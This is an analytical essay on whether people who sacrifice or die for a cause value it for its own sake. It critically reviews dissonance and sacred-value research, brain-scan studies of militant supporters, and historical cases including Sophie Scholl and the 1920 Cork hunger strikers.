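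Students who were free to refuse to argue for higher fees did not end up supporting them more than students who were not. On a scale from 1 to 9, support averaged 2.60 in the first group and 2.66 in the second, although the first group did feel freer. Both groups were slightly more favourable than the students who had written about something else, who averaged 2.14. So arguing for the increase had a small effect, but the researchers could not detect any added effect of choosing to do so. The students may just have persuaded themselves by thinking up reasons. Those who argued for higher fees did feel more uncomfortable, as dissonance theory predicts, but among those free to refuse, the most uncomfortable tended to be the least favourable to the increase.

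The result from Vaidis and colleagues weakens the theory that psychologists use to explain why suffering should raise the value of a cause, and especially why it should matter that the person suffered willingly. But they did not test effort justification, and spending five minutes on an essay about fees is no sacrifice. They based their experiment on one that had only ten participants per group and found a very large effect. Aronson and Mills had 21 per group, which is not much better. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to critics, Sleegers et al. (2024) say that studies throughout the field have been too small.

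Evidence from outside the laboratory also casts doubt on the idea that a sacrifice can turn a cause into an end. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint written in response to the replication, reviews research on military conscription, hazing in American fraternities, and religious groups whose prophecies failed. It concludes that harsh or forced participation did not lead people to justify what they had gone through. Fraternities with more hazing did not have more solidarity, and cults tended not to survive a failed prophecy. *Explaining Lifelong Loyalty*, a study of identity fusion (a felt oneness with a group), describes earlier findings on painful group experiences as mixed. In one set of experiments, failure and defeat made groups more cohesive only when members had freely chosen the task or were already committed.

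It is still plausible that giving things up for a cause sometimes deepens a person's attachment to it. But the evidence is too weak to assume that this happened to the organiser just because she gave up a great deal. Prison might equally have weakened her attachment.

### Taking the price as proof

In *On Sacrifice* (2012), the philosopher Moshe Halbertal discusses a related mistake about what a sacrifice shows. He distinguishes sacrificing to someone, as when a worshipper offers a gift to God, from sacrificing for something, as when a soldier gives up his life for his country. Sacrificing for others is part of what makes morality possible, but he thinks misguided self-sacrifice does far more damage than excessive self-love.

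One of Halbertal's cases is a terrorist who makes no attempt to escape punishment because he wants to prove that his aim was worth risking his life for. According to Kavvanah's *Moshe Halbertal* (2012), a blog post about Halbertal's book, he replies that a legitimate moral demand may require a sacrifice, but a sacrifice never makes a wrong act legitimate. The philosopher Thomas Nagel put the point about violence more bluntly: "If it's wrong, sacrifice won't make it right." First Things' *Self-transcendence and sacrifice* identifies the book's most disturbing example as Heinrich Himmler, who presented the murder of the Jews as a frightening task that required its perpetrators to overcome themselves. The perpetrators may have found the killing hard, but that does not justify it.

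The philosopher Helga Varden similarly says in *Review of Sidney Axinn's Sacrifice and Value* (2021) that if our sacrifices do not help the people we care about, "we have erred rather than created value". She also doubts that an act must involve sacrifice to be valuable. She usually makes tea for her wife with joy, for example, and it doesn't feel like a sacrifice.

Halbertal and Varden are discussing what is right or valuable, not what a person wants for its own sake, but the tea is a useful example for both questions. Varden may want her wife's comfort for its own sake although she sacrifices nothing for it, while the terrorist may give his life for something he wants only as a means. The mistake Halbertal describes could also help to produce a new end. The organiser might reason that she would never have gone to prison for a bad cause, and conclude that land reform must be a matter of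 justice. Although her reasoning would be poor, she may then really start to want land reform as justice and care less whether it feeds anyone.

### What a death can change

All these ways of acquiring an end take time, and the person has to be alive. Losing her job and going to prison could have changed what the organiser wanted by the time she died, but her death could not, because she had no wants afterwards. Some people die slowly enough for their wants to change along the way. A hunger striker who refuses food for two months might begin in order to win better conditions for prisoners and come to want something else, such as never to give in. But the weeks of hunger would have changed him, rather than the death itself, and he need not have had the new want when he began.

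A death can change the ends of the people left behind. Halbertal discusses how past sacrifices come to bind later generations and hold political communities together. The organiser's comrades may have been lukewarm about land reform until the soldiers shot her, and afterwards cared about it above all else. People could then easily assume that it had mattered just as much to her.

The comrades may not want land reform for its own sake either. Some may want it as a means of honouring her, so that she will not have died in vain. Unlike her, they are still alive, so a change in circumstances could show which motive they have. Suppose they learn that she died in a road accident and that the party invented the story about the soldiers. Those who had come to want land reform for itself would carry on, while those fighting only to give meaning to her sacrifice would lose their reason to.

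### If ends keep changing, are there any?

A goal can be terminal without being permanent. Whether it is terminal depends on how it relates to a person's other wants and beliefs at a given time, and that relation may last only a week. A child who on Monday wants above all to see the sea, and has forgotten about it by Friday, did want to see it for its own sake. So even if a prison sentence can give someone a new end, people can still have terminal goals. The complaint in the LessWrong thread that a person with disordered values has no terminal values seems to confuse being terminal with being permanent. Changing ends are real, though they are harder for an observer to identify.

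The AI researcher Richard Ngo raises a more serious objection, that the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is itself confused. He compares goals to genes. No gene is really terminal, in the sense of being a payload that other, instrumental genes exist to pass on by helping the organism reproduce. The genes for chlorophyll evolved early, later genes evolved to fit in with them, and it is now hard to replace them without breaking everything that depends on them. Yet if we called them terminal, we could still predict correctly that a plant's other genes would evolve in ways that help to pass them on.

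Ngo thinks human values grow in much the same way. We start with a few early values and develop strategies for satisfying them. These strategies become goals themselves and lead to further strategies. He would ask which goals have power over which others and how easily a person could replace each one, rather than which goals are terminal. On this description, the organiser first wanted to feed children and adopted land reform as a strategy. Twenty years later, her friendships, daily work and reputation all depend on it. Land reform governs most of what she does and would be very hard to replace, and Ngo sees no need to ask further whether she wants it for its own sake.

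One reply was that there is a further question, because losing a belief undermines only some goals. If spinach isn't healthy, someone who eats it only for their health is mistaken in wanting it, but someone who just likes it can't be mistaken in that way. A goal can control much of a person's life and still rest on a belief in this way. If the organiser would immediately drop land reform on learning that it feeds nobody, we can infer little about why she wants it from how much it controls her daily life.

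Another reply questioned how often strategies become goals. Many people do a job for decades without growing to love it, and people sometimes love a thing the first time they try it, even though it served no earlier goal. If all values grew out of strategies, neither should be so common. This is as much a problem for Allport as for Ngo, since both need to explain why the sailor came to love the sea when so many clerks never came to love filing.

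A third respondent partly agreed with Ngo and compared a person's goals to a growing organisation. The founders hire staff to help them and usually dismiss those who stop being useful. But some employees are hard to dismiss, and they may eventually push the founders around or force them out. This seems the most accurate picture, because it allows for goals that began as means and have become partly independent. It also keeps the distinction between means and ends, since we can still ask how much of its importance a goal would keep if it no longer served the goal it was adopted for.

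The organiser may value land reform partly for its own sake. Suppose that by the end of her life she values reform in itself at 20, feeding the children at 40 and her own life at 25, and believes that her death will secure both reform and food, which would otherwise be lost. Together they are worth 60 to her, so she chooses to die. If she stopped believing that reform would feed the children, she would still want it and work for it, but she would not die for it. She would have died for the children even if she had never come to want reform for itself. In this case, prison would have made land reform one of her ends without affecting whether she died.

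## Surveys of people who say they would die for a cause

Researchers have asked students, prisoners and soldiers at the front what they would give up for a cause. The answers are mainly about how strong a goal is. To learn whether the goal is terminal, we also need to know what the person thinks the sacrifice would be for.

### Cause, group and personal standing

A sacred value is one that a person refuses to trade for money or other material benefits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock introduced the idea to explain how people react when religious and economic demands clash. The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Jeremy Ginges later extended it to anything people refuse to trade, so democracy or a homeland can be sacred to someone with no religion. In one study, researchers asked people in Spain how much money they would accept to give up their position on democracy. The options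 ran from nothing to a million euros, plus "never", and democracy counted as sacred for anyone who chose "never". Taken at face value, that answer suggests that the person values the cause as an end in itself.

Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group or a cause. Researchers including William Swann, Ángel Gómez and Harvey Whitehouse developed the idea. They often measure it by showing people pictures of two circles, one for the self and one for the group, that overlap to different degrees, much as Cialdini measured closeness between two people. Only people who choose complete overlap count as fused. This account suggests that people die for their group.

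In Kruglanski's theory of the quest for significance, a person's ultimate goal is their own standing. Kauppinen doubted that this quest explains suicide bombing. Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, combines it with the other two ideas. He thinks fighters seek "ontological significance", roughly a secure sense of who they are and what their group is. This may describe many fighters well, but it merges the cause, the group and the self into a single motive, so we can't use it to determine which of them a fighter wants for its own sake.

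### Fifty-six fighters at Kudilah

*The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez and Atran, 2017) reports on men who were already risking their lives. In early 2016, the research team interviewed 56 men who had fought the Islamic State (ISIS) at the village of Kudilah in northern Iraq. Nineteen were Peshmerga (soldiers of the Kurdish regional government), 17 were Kurds in the Iraqi army, and 20 belonged to a Sunni Arab militia. The team also ran 14 online studies with a total of 6,649 people in Spain.

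From earlier interviews, the researchers had drawn up a list of values that seemed to be sacred to the fighters. Each man ranked them and picked the one he could not live without. Most of the Kurds chose either an independent Kurdistan or "Kurdeity", meaning Kurdish language, heritage and land, while 55% of the Arab militiamen chose a united Iraq. Every man was fused with at least one group, and more than 90% were fused with their families. (The paper and its supplement disagree about how many Peshmerga were fused with the Peshmerga. One gives 79% and the other 100%.)

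The interviewers then asked each man whether he would die for his sacred values, or defend them by letting his family suffer, killing civilians, carrying out a suicide attack, or torturing women and children who had crucial information. He scored a point for each act he said he would commit for at least one value. The Peshmerga averaged 2.56 out of 5, the Iraqi army Kurds 1.82 and the militiamen 1.70.

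This score doesn't quite measure readiness to die. The fighter would die in only two of the five acts, so a man who would do the other three but refuse to die scores 3, while one who would die but never harm a civilian or his family may score only 1. The answers were also not very consistent. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.55, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Atran wrote in 2025 that such questions had been reliable in all the studies, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. In Spain, the researchers asked about milder acts, such as losing a job or going to jail, as well as dying. In the online study of 816 people described below, alpha was 0.85.

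The team also asked the fighters to choose between a value and a group. A man had to imagine, for example, that his family had abandoned Kurdeity, and decide whether to stay with them and give it up or leave them and keep it. He answered by dragging a circle that stood for himself towards either the group or the value. The researchers tried to set each man's two most important groups against his two most important values, which made four choices. Of the men, 86% chose a value over a group at least once, and 59% chose one over their family. Men who made either choice tended to score higher on the scale of sacrifices.

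The figure of 86% doesn't show that these men usually put the cause first, because a man who tossed a coin for each of the four choices would pick a value at least once about 94% of the time. Gómez and Atran give no separate figure for comrades, and they inferred some men's choices about family. If a man ranked his comrades above his family and chose a value over his comrades, they assumed he would choose it over his family too. Leaving relatives who have given up on Kurdeity is also different from letting them die for it.

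Civilians in Spain mostly made the opposite choice. In one study, 545 people named a group they were fused with and a value that was sacred to them. Most named their family as the group, and more than 77% of participants chose family over the value. Those who chose the value were more willing to make sacrifices for it, but this choice accounted for only about 4% of the variation in participants' answers about making sacrifices.

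Gómez and Atran use the term "devoted actor" for someone who is fused with a group and shares a sacred value with it. They expect such people to be especially willing to make sacrifices when they feel threatened. To test this, they randomly assigned 816 people in Spain to write about either the 2004 Madrid train bombings or an unrelated subject. About 22% of the participants were fused with Spain, and about 24% considered democracy sacred. Participants with both traits who had just written about the bombings were the most willing to make sacrifices for democracy. The researchers couldn't randomly assign fusion or sacred values, so the study doesn't show that these traits cause the willingness.

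### Strength of conviction

ISIS and Kurdish fighters told the researchers that physical strength mattered less than "spiritual" strength, which they described as courage and belief in what they were fighting for. The researchers therefore asked people to rate the physical and spiritual strength of their own side and their enemies by making a drawing of a muscular body larger or smaller. At Kudilah, men who rated their own side's spiritual strength higher relative to that of ISIS were willing to make more sacrifices, while relative physical strength made no reliable difference. *Spiritual over physical formidability* (Tossell, 2022) reports 11 studies with 3,285 people in six countries, in which those who rated their own spiritual strength higher were more willing to fight and make sacrifices for others.

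Gómez and Atran take such results as evidence against the view that fighters weigh costs and benefits. But when a man says that his side believes deeply in its cause and that he would die for it, both answers may express the same attitude. The result for physical strength is also hard to interpret, because a stronger enemy makes fighting more dangerous but can make it more necessary. The courier weighs the chance that her errand will help against the value of her life, and the size of her army is not a measure of either.

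### Guns and abortion

*Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2021) compared sacred values and identity fusion with moral convictions, which are views a person sees as matters of right and wrong. It reported three studies on gun rights and three on abortion. All but one included people on both sides of the issue. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as "My position on gun control is non-negotiable" (sacred values) and "I am one with my position on gun control" (fusion). They also said how strongly their position rested on their moral beliefs. The outcome measure was how far they agreed with seven statements about fighting and dying for that position, including "I would sacrifice my life if it advanced my position on gun control".

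The table shows whether each measure still helped predict this willingness after the researchers controlled for the other two. The last column gives the share of the variation in willingness that all three explained together.

| Issue and country | People | Fusion | Sacred values | Moral convictions | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns, United States | 291 | Yes | Yes | No | 19% |
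| Guns, United States | 108 | Yes | No | No | 28% |
| Guns, United States | 113 | Borderline | No | No | 14% |
| Abortion, United States | 275 | Yes | No | No | 20% |
| Abortion, United States | 288 | Yes | No | Yes | 22% |
| Abortion, Spain | 197 | Yes | No | No | 12% |

Fusion was the best predictor throughout, though it left most of the variation unexplained. The researchers found no sign that people with both fusion and sacred values were more willing than the two separate effects would suggest, which counts against the devoted actor idea. Martel and colleagues point out that sacred values may matter more in wartime. Fusion may also have predicted well partly because its questions were better. The fusion questions concern positive feelings, while the sacred values questions concern what a person would refuse to give up.

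Fusion's success as a predictor doesn't show what these people wanted for its own sake. One statement used to measure fusion was "I am strong because of my position on gun control". People who agree with that may want gun control, or they may want to feel strong. Participants in these studies also rated their oneness with a cause rather than a group, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that they would die for other people.

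The Spanish study tried to separate the self from the cause. A week or more after participants had answered questions about abortion, the researchers gave some of them feedback, supposedly from psychologists, that they had misjudged themselves on traits such as shyness and stubbornness. Fusion and moral conviction each predicted willingness to fight and die much more strongly among these people than among those who got no feedback. The feedback was unrelated to abortion, so this result supports the view that people defend a cause partly to defend themselves. The support is only partial, because the feedback mainly widened the gap between people with high and low fusion and had no clear effect on average willingness.

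### Why someone might refuse the money

People may refuse to sell even things they want only as a means, so refusing to sell a position is weaker evidence than it seems that a person wants the cause for its own sake. If the organiser thought that land reform was the only way to feed the children, she would turn down a bribe to abandon it. To find out whether she wanted reform for itself, we would have to offer her what she hoped it would bring, such as guaranteed food for every child in the district, in return for giving up on reform. If she wanted reform only for the children's sake, she should accept.

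The Spanish question about democracy is also hard to interpret because one person's opinion hardly affects whether Spain remains a democracy, and participants were free to donate the money. Somebody who wanted only to protect democracy could therefore take a million euros and give it to people who defend it. Those who answered "never" may have felt that selling one's convictions is wrong, or may just have known that they couldn't change their minds for money. Their answer also doesn't mean that they valued democracy infinitely, since the question stopped at a million euros and they gave up nothing by refusing.

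In some studies, researchers offered religious people real money to write "I don't believe in God" anonymously on a piece of paper and burn it. Nobody else would know what they had written, so a wish to look loyal is a poor explanation for refusing. Writing the sentence also wouldn't make anybody less religious. The refusal looks more like that of the prisoner who would not renounce her faith, though fear of God's punishment could also explain it. Atran (2017) describes devoted actors as people who act from duty, whatever the likely risks or rewards. If he is right, a sacred value is often a rule about what one must never do, and we can't assume that someone who holds it would do whatever best served the cause.

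Money can also change the meaning of a choice. Atran reports that when researchers added payments to proposed peace deals that involved sacred values, support for violence against the deals tended to rise. If people had just been weighing one benefit against another, the money should have made the deals more attractive, or at least no less so. The payments seem to have made a painful compromise look like a sale. Offering money is therefore a poor altered-situation test, because someone who wants independence only to end conscription might still be insulted by an offer of money to give it up.

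### Brain scans of militant supporters

Surveys can't show how people reach their answers, so some researchers have turned to brain scans. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, scanned 30 Pakistani men in Barcelona who supported Lashkar-e-Taiba, the militant group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. They had chosen the most radical of the 146 men they surveyed. In the scanner, each man rated from 1 to 7 how willing he was to fight and die for values he held sacred and for others he didn't. His sacred values might include a ban on caricatures of the Prophet Muhammad.

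The average rating was 6.6 for sacred values and 3.8 for the others. When a value was sacred, the men also answered about three-quarters of a second faster and showed less activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to deliberation and weighing drawbacks. Hamid and colleagues conclude that people rely less on weighing benefits and drawbacks when they decide about sacred values.

The men may not have been calculating when they answered, but they could have done so years before. Hamid and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that a sacred value may work as a stored answer. A man who had long ago decided that fighting was the best way to protect his family could also answer quickly and without much thought. We therefore can't tell from the scans whether fighting is an end for him or a means he has stopped questioning.

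In a related study, *Ventromedial and dorsolateral prefrontal interactions underlie will to fight and die* (2019), Pretus, Hamid and colleagues asked supporters of the Kashmiri cause how willing they were to fight and die for various values. These supporters want Kashmir to become part of Pakistan. According to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, greater willingness went with more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area linked to how much people value something. It also went with less activity in an area linked to weighing material costs, and with a weaker connection between the two areas.

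According to earlier work that Hamid and colleagues cite, the first area also responds when people choose between sums of money. Most people want money only as a means, so the area seems to track something closer to what reinforcement learning calls value than to what it calls reward. Its activity therefore can't show that someone would want a cause even if it led to nothing else.

Hamid and colleagues also tested whether other people's opinions influenced the men. They showed each man what they said was the average rating given by Pakistanis in Barcelona, which was sometimes two points below his own. In those cases, the men said they were less willing to fight and die when they rated the values again, and the drop was about the same for sacred values as for the others. But when the researchers reached 18 of the men six months later, almost all their sacred values were still sacred.

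These men may have kept a cause as an end while changing their minds about what they should do for it. They may also have said they would die for it partly to conform to their community, because they thought others would say the same. To Hamid and colleagues, the scans appear to rule out posturing. That seems too strong, because a man repeating what his friends expect of him would also answer fast and without weighing what he would lose.

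### From answers to acts

Saying that you would die for a cause carries little risk, and people often choose differently when the consequences are real. In *What We Say and What We Do* (2012), Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people a choice between keeping money and sparing another person from painful electric shocks. People who faced the real choice chose the money more often than people who only imagined it. When the researchers described the imagined situation in more detail, the answers came closer to what people did in the real one.

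People's real choices can differ from their imagined ones without being more selfish. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn and colleagues told participants that five mice would get a painful shock unless they pressed a button to shock one other mouse instead. (No mouse actually got a shock.) People who only imagined this dilemma were about twice as likely to leave the button alone as people who thought it was real, and the second group's answers to other imaginary dilemmas didn't predict what they did. So we can't correct a survey about dying for a cause just by assuming that everyone exaggerates their willingness, because some people who say they wouldn't die for their country may be wrong too.

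Neither experiment put participants in danger, but the fighters at Kudilah had already faced it. Twenty-nine of the 56 had been wounded in battle, and they reported being willing to make more sacrifices than the unwounded men did. Gómez and Atran take this as a sign that fighters' words match their actions. But whether a man is wounded also depends on luck and on where his commander sends him. These men were wounded before the interview, so their injuries may have made them more committed, as the theory of effort justification would suggest.

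Research from the 2011 Libyan civil war comes closer to measuring a real choice. Martel and colleagues report that fusion with a battalion was linked to whether its members had volunteered to fight at the front or provided support behind it. Gómez and Atran object that the researchers didn't ask about values, so the study can't show whether the men went to the front for their comrades or for the cause. Atran also reports that jihadists in Spanish prisons stayed fused with their group and their religion over several years, unlike a comparison group of gang members. But the researchers measured the prisoners' perceived fusion at sentencing and at the time of the study, so the comparison seems to depend partly on memory.

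To show that survey answers predict conduct, researchers would have to record the answers first and then see what people did. They would also need to follow many people, because few ever die for a cause, far fewer than qualify as devoted actors. Atran classified 49% of respondents as devoted actors in a 2025 survey of 613 people in Taiwan who would probably have to respond to an invasion, such as reservists and paramedics. Even a survey that predicted conduct perfectly would not show whether people valued the cause as an end in itself.

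Kudilah could have provided a small test of this kind. A second battle began there in late March 2016, soon after the interviews, but Gómez and Atran don't report what the 56 men did in it. The team had hoped to interview 60 men but fell short, partly because some on its list had died or been wounded before it could reach them.

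## Life histories of people who died for a cause

Biographers can often read what a person wrote before anyone knew how their life would end. Letters, earlier choices and refused offers may show what the person would have done in different circumstances, which the death alone cannot show.

### Sophie Scholl's refusal

On 18 February 1943, Sophie Scholl, 21, and her brother Hans left more than a thousand anti-Nazi leaflets around the University of Munich. She pushed the last pile off a balcony. A caretaker saw the sheets falling and seized them. The state executed them four days later. Some admirers have described her death as a sacrifice she chose in advance, and one historian called the leafleting pure suicide.

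Another historian, Hans Günter Hockerts, gives good reasons in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2021) to reject both descriptions. The Scholls timed their visit so that they could disappear into the crowd when lectures ended. They had also agreed to deny everything if caught, and had a story ready to explain their empty suitcase (Sophie was going to fetch clean laundry from her parents' home). Questioned in separate rooms, they kept this up for about twelve hours, until the Gestapo produced 140 stamps from their flat and caught them contradicting each other about a draft leaflet in Hans's pocket. People who want to die don't usually plan their escape and then lie all night to save their lives. The University of Oxford's podcast *Traces of the White Rose, Part Two* (2023) includes a letter Sophie wrote the evening before the arrest, when she had been listening to Schubert's *Trout Quintet*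 and longed for spring.

After Sophie Scholl confessed, her interrogator, Robert Mohr, asked whether on reflection she wanted to distance herself from her brother and from what she had done. According to the transcript, she answered that she still thought she had done the best she could for her people, regretted nothing and would accept the consequences. Because of this refusal, Kauppinen classed her with people who choose an act they know will kill them.

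Whether Scholl was choosing between life and death depends on what she thought Mohr was offering. He promised her nothing in the question Hockerts reports. Zoske's biography *Sophie Scholl* (2020) says that the death sentence was certain from the start, and that Hitler and Himmler very probably decided it on 20 February, the day of the interrogation in which she said she regretted nothing. If she thought that recanting might save her, she ranked something above her life. But if she guessed that she would be executed either way, she showed only that she preferred to die without recanting. Mohr wrote about her after the war, but he isn't a reliable witness. He claimed to have left the Gestapo after meeting her, which the Center for White Rose Studies' *Gestapo Interrogation Transcripts* calls a whitewash, because he went on to interrogate her friend Willi Graf under a more senior title.

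Her answer is also consistent with several possible ends. She spoke of the good of her people, which would make the leaflets a means, but she was talking to a policeman building a treason case, and a patriotic answer was also a defence. Her cellmate, Else Gebel, later told Scholl's parents about two other remarks, which Kauppinen quotes. In one, Scholl said her death wouldn't matter if their actions shook and awakened thousands of people. In the other, she wondered whether dying of an illness would have the same meaning. The first is about what the resistance would achieve and the second is about her own life, but our only source for both is Gebel, who was writing to a bereaved family. Scholl's best-known words, that somebody had to make a start, come from her trial, but Zoske notes that the court's minutes record nothing the defendants said, so somebody else must have preserved them.

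She may also have acted for her brother Hans. Hockerts wonders whether she went to the university to move closer to the centre of the group, or because she was devoted to Hans and didn't want to let him down. Two or three days earlier, she had offered to join him in painting slogans on walls at night, and he had refused because he thought it too risky for a girl. Her answer to Mohr can't show whether she acted for the cause or for Hans, because Mohr asked her to give up both at once. We would know more if he had let her disown the leaflets and still stand by Hans.

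Her goal may also have been to protect her friends. She told the Gestapo that she had helped to write the fifth leaflet, which Zoske says was untrue, and the siblings took most of the blame. But Center for White Rose Studies' *Censorship* points out that she also named friends repeatedly, and even said that one of them, Traute Lafrenz, had been carrying a leaflet that morning. So protecting her friends did not govern everything she said, though a frightened person can betray someone she wants to protect. Of her possible goals, the evidence comes close to ruling out only a wish to die.

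### Two deaths on 25 October 1920

On 11 August 1920, during the Irish War of Independence, republican prisoners in Cork Gaol stopped eating and demanded their release. The next day, British forces arrested the Lord Mayor of Cork, Terence MacSwiney, who also refused food. A court martial convicted him and the authorities moved him to Brixton Prison in London, where he died on 25 October after 74 days without food. A few hours later Joseph Murphy, a county council employee, died in Cork on the 76th day of his fast.

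MacSwiney wrote during the strike that if he died "the fruit will exceed the cost a thousand fold", and that this thought made him happy. Kauppinen quotes the remark. If MacSwiney meant it, he expected his death to achieve something and was not just following a rule regardless of the consequences. Feinberg's reply about Lincoln and the piglets also applies to an egoist who might say that MacSwiney died for the happiness.

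It is harder to say what he counted as fruit. It could have been independence, the honour of Ireland or his own place in its memory. The Lord Mayor's fast made headlines around the world, so he had good reason to expect fame, and Diotima's explanation of Alcestis would fit him well. He might also have hoped for heaven. According to Doherty's *Cork Hunger Strike, 1920*, a few Catholic clergymen, mostly in England, condemned the strike as suicide, but most of those who wrote about it in Ireland saw the strikers as soldiers giving their lives for their country. A devout striker could therefore believe that God would reward an act he might otherwise have thought a grave sin.

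Murphy left hardly any words of his own, and what others wrote about him is often unreliable. University College Cork's *Volunteer (Patrick) Joseph Murphy* cites a newspaper that gave his age as 17 and a military inquiry that gave it as 24, but his reported date of birth would make him 25. The college's account also repeats a claim that he took neither food nor drink throughout his fast, which can't be right, because nobody survives 76 days without fluids. The inquiry found that food was always available to him and that he was of sound mind. Those findings would rule out coercion and delirium, but the inquiry was British, and by concluding that he had "feloniously" killed himself, it blamed him and not the government.

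Murphy had less reason than MacSwiney to expect fame, although a crowd gathered at the prison gates every evening to pray for the strikers. Century Ireland's *Second Cork Gaol hunger striker, Joseph Murphy, dies surrounded by family* reports that nobody told him that MacSwiney was dead, or that a fellow prisoner, Michael Fitzgerald, had died eight days earlier, so he can't have been trying to match them. It also reports that the authorities had accused Murphy of possessing a bomb, but his father said it was a small piece of iron that he had brought home as a curiosity.

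Murphy may have been protesting at his own treatment as much as serving the republic. According to Century Ireland's account of his inquest, Fitzgerald fasted in protest at not being brought to trial. The prisoners' public statements count against a purely personal motive. When a local unionist asked the government to review the doubtful cases, the prisoners announced that they would not accept a partial release. In October they cabled MacSwiney that they were "prepared for death if need be in the cause of the Republic". But these were group statements, and Murphy may have agreed with every word or just gone along with the others.

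Kauppinen uses Murphy's death as his example of one that went nearly unnoticed and made no difference, but this isn't quite true of Cork. Crowds lined the route of the funeral there, and a man who commanded the firing party at the grave recalled that every young man in the area then joined his company. But the effects of what Murphy did don't show why he did it, and the same is true of the prisoners who built the bridge over the River Kwai.

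The hunger strikers who survived provide better evidence. Nine other prisoners in Cork fasted for 94 days, until 12 November, 18 days longer than Murphy. They began eating again after two appeals described in Century Ireland's *Cork hunger strike ends after 94 days*. The Bishop of Cork argued that MacSwiney had already drawn the world's attention to Ireland and that more deaths could add nothing. Arthur Griffith, a leader of the republican party Sinn Féin, told the men that they had been prepared to die for Ireland and should now prepare to live for it.

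This was close to an altered-situation test. The men stopped when they learned that dying would no longer help, so they seem to have regarded starving as a means. Their stopping rules out, in their case, a wish for martyrdom and a rule of never eating until the government gave in. But the appeals also praised the men's sacrifice, which allowed each man to eat without dishonour and without deserting the others. Someone who had fasted only out of loyalty to his comrades would therefore have stopped too.

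Murphy might have eaten if the two letters had come three weeks earlier. As far as anyone can tell, he died while others survived because of his physical strength and the date of the letters, not because he wanted something different.

### Suicide attackers who may have wanted to die

In *The Myth of Martyrdom* (2013), the criminologist Adam Lankford argues that many suicide attackers are suicidal, for much the same reasons as other people who kill themselves. Their communities condemn suicide but honour martyrs, so the cause gives them a permitted way to die. He was disputing what was, according to his *Précis of The Myth of Martyrdom* (2014), the usual view among scholars, that suicide attackers are psychologically normal people who give up their lives for an ideology. If Lankford is right, the suicidal attackers wanted death, or at least the relief it would bring, and the cause was a means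 to it.

*How many suicide terrorists are suicidal?* (McCauley, 2014) objected that Lankford had found risk factors for suicide in only about 40 of roughly 3,500 suicide attackers in recent decades. Many people with such risk factors never attempt suicide, so McCauley, a psychologist, suggested that perhaps 1% of the attackers were suicidal. This estimate is hardly better than Lankford's, because nobody has studied the private lives of most of the 3,500, and we can't assume that the rest had no risk factors. If Lankford had examined 60 lives closely and found risk factors in 40, the rate in his sample would be two-thirds, but it could be applied to attackers in general only if he had chosen the 60 without knowing what he would find.

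Other critics disputed Lankford's reasoning. In *Suicide terrorism and post-mortem benefits*, Gray and Dickins (2014) thought that he had not fully made the case that martyrdom offers a way around the ban on suicide. In *The myth of the myth of martyrdom*, Sela and Shackelford (2014) found little theoretical or empirical support for his view and said that he neglected religious belief. This omission is important because someone who expects to live on in paradise may look eager to die without being tired of life. Gibbs, another commentator, was persuaded and even suggested prescribing more antidepressants in populations prone to terrorism. Lankford (2014) defended his view in *Evidence that suicide terrorists are suicidal*, and Varaine (2023) has since argued for the same conclusion in *Dying to die*.

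The Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari and his colleagues had more direct evidence, because they examined attackers who were still alive. In *Personality Characteristics of "Self Martyrs"/"Suicide Bombers" and Organizers of Suicide Attacks* (2010), they interviewed and tested three groups of Palestinian prisoners in Israel: men who had set out, or been about to set out, to die in an attack, men who had organised such attacks, and men imprisoned for other political violence.

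| Group | Men | Signs of depression | Suicidal tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be suicide attackers | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| Organisers | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Other prisoners | 12 | 1 | 0 |

If the first and last groups were alike, a gap as wide as six against none would arise by chance in only about two of every hundred such studies. Merari's team also judged most of the would-be attackers to be anxious and dependent on others, which would make it hard for them to refuse a recruiter. The team described the suicidal tendencies as short of a clinical disorder.

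The comparison groups make this much better evidence than a list of cases. All three groups were in prison, so imprisonment alone doesn't explain why the would-be attackers were more depressed. But the would-be attackers had failed at what they had expected to be the last act of their lives, which might depress anyone. They may also differ from men whose attacks succeed, for instance by being more hesitant. The sociologists Robert Brym and Bader Araj raised objections of this kind in *Are Suicide Bombers Suicidal?* (2012). In their interviews, relatives and friends of dead attackers described few signs of depression. But families have reasons to remember a martyr as contented, so this evidence isn't decisive either. Even in Merari's figures, nine of the 15 would-be attackers showed no suicidal tendencies.

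A person can be suicidal and also want a cause for its own sake, but depression makes their death weaker evidence of how strongly they wanted it. The courier believed her errand would add 10 percentage points to the chance of independence, so she had to value independence more than ten times as much as her life. If despair had cut the value she placed on her life to a tenth of what it was, she would have gone even if she valued independence only slightly more than she had once valued her life. If she wanted to die, she might have gone without caring about independence at all.

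An attacker who used the cause only as a respectable way to die should also have accepted an equally honoured death for another cause. To find out whether this was true of a particular attacker, we would need to know whether he would have accepted such a death and whether he would have preferred to live and serve his own cause. The organisers in Merari's study served the same cause by living, which suggests that devotion to the cause was not enough to explain who volunteered to die.

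### Rescuers who lived to explain themselves

People who risk their lives and survive can at least describe what they were thinking. The Carnegie Hero Fund gives medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to an extraordinary degree to save others. For *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (2014), the psychologists David Rand and Ziv Epstein collected published interviews with 51 medal recipients and asked 312 people to rate how intuitive or deliberate each recipient's decision had been. The raters judged the decisions overwhelmingly intuitive, even in emergencies when the rescuer would have had time to think.

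If these accounts are accurate, most of the rescuers did not work out what they would gain before they acted, which makes it less likely that they were calculating how to avoid guilt or win praise. It doesn't show that they wanted the victim's life for its own sake, because a man whose parents always praised him for bravery might run into a burning house out of habit. The accounts may also be inaccurate, since the rescuers were talking to reporters after the event, and it is more modest to say "I just acted" than "I weighed my life against hers". They also leave out people who deliberated and stayed on the bank, because they received no medal, and rescuers who drowned, because they could not be interviewed.

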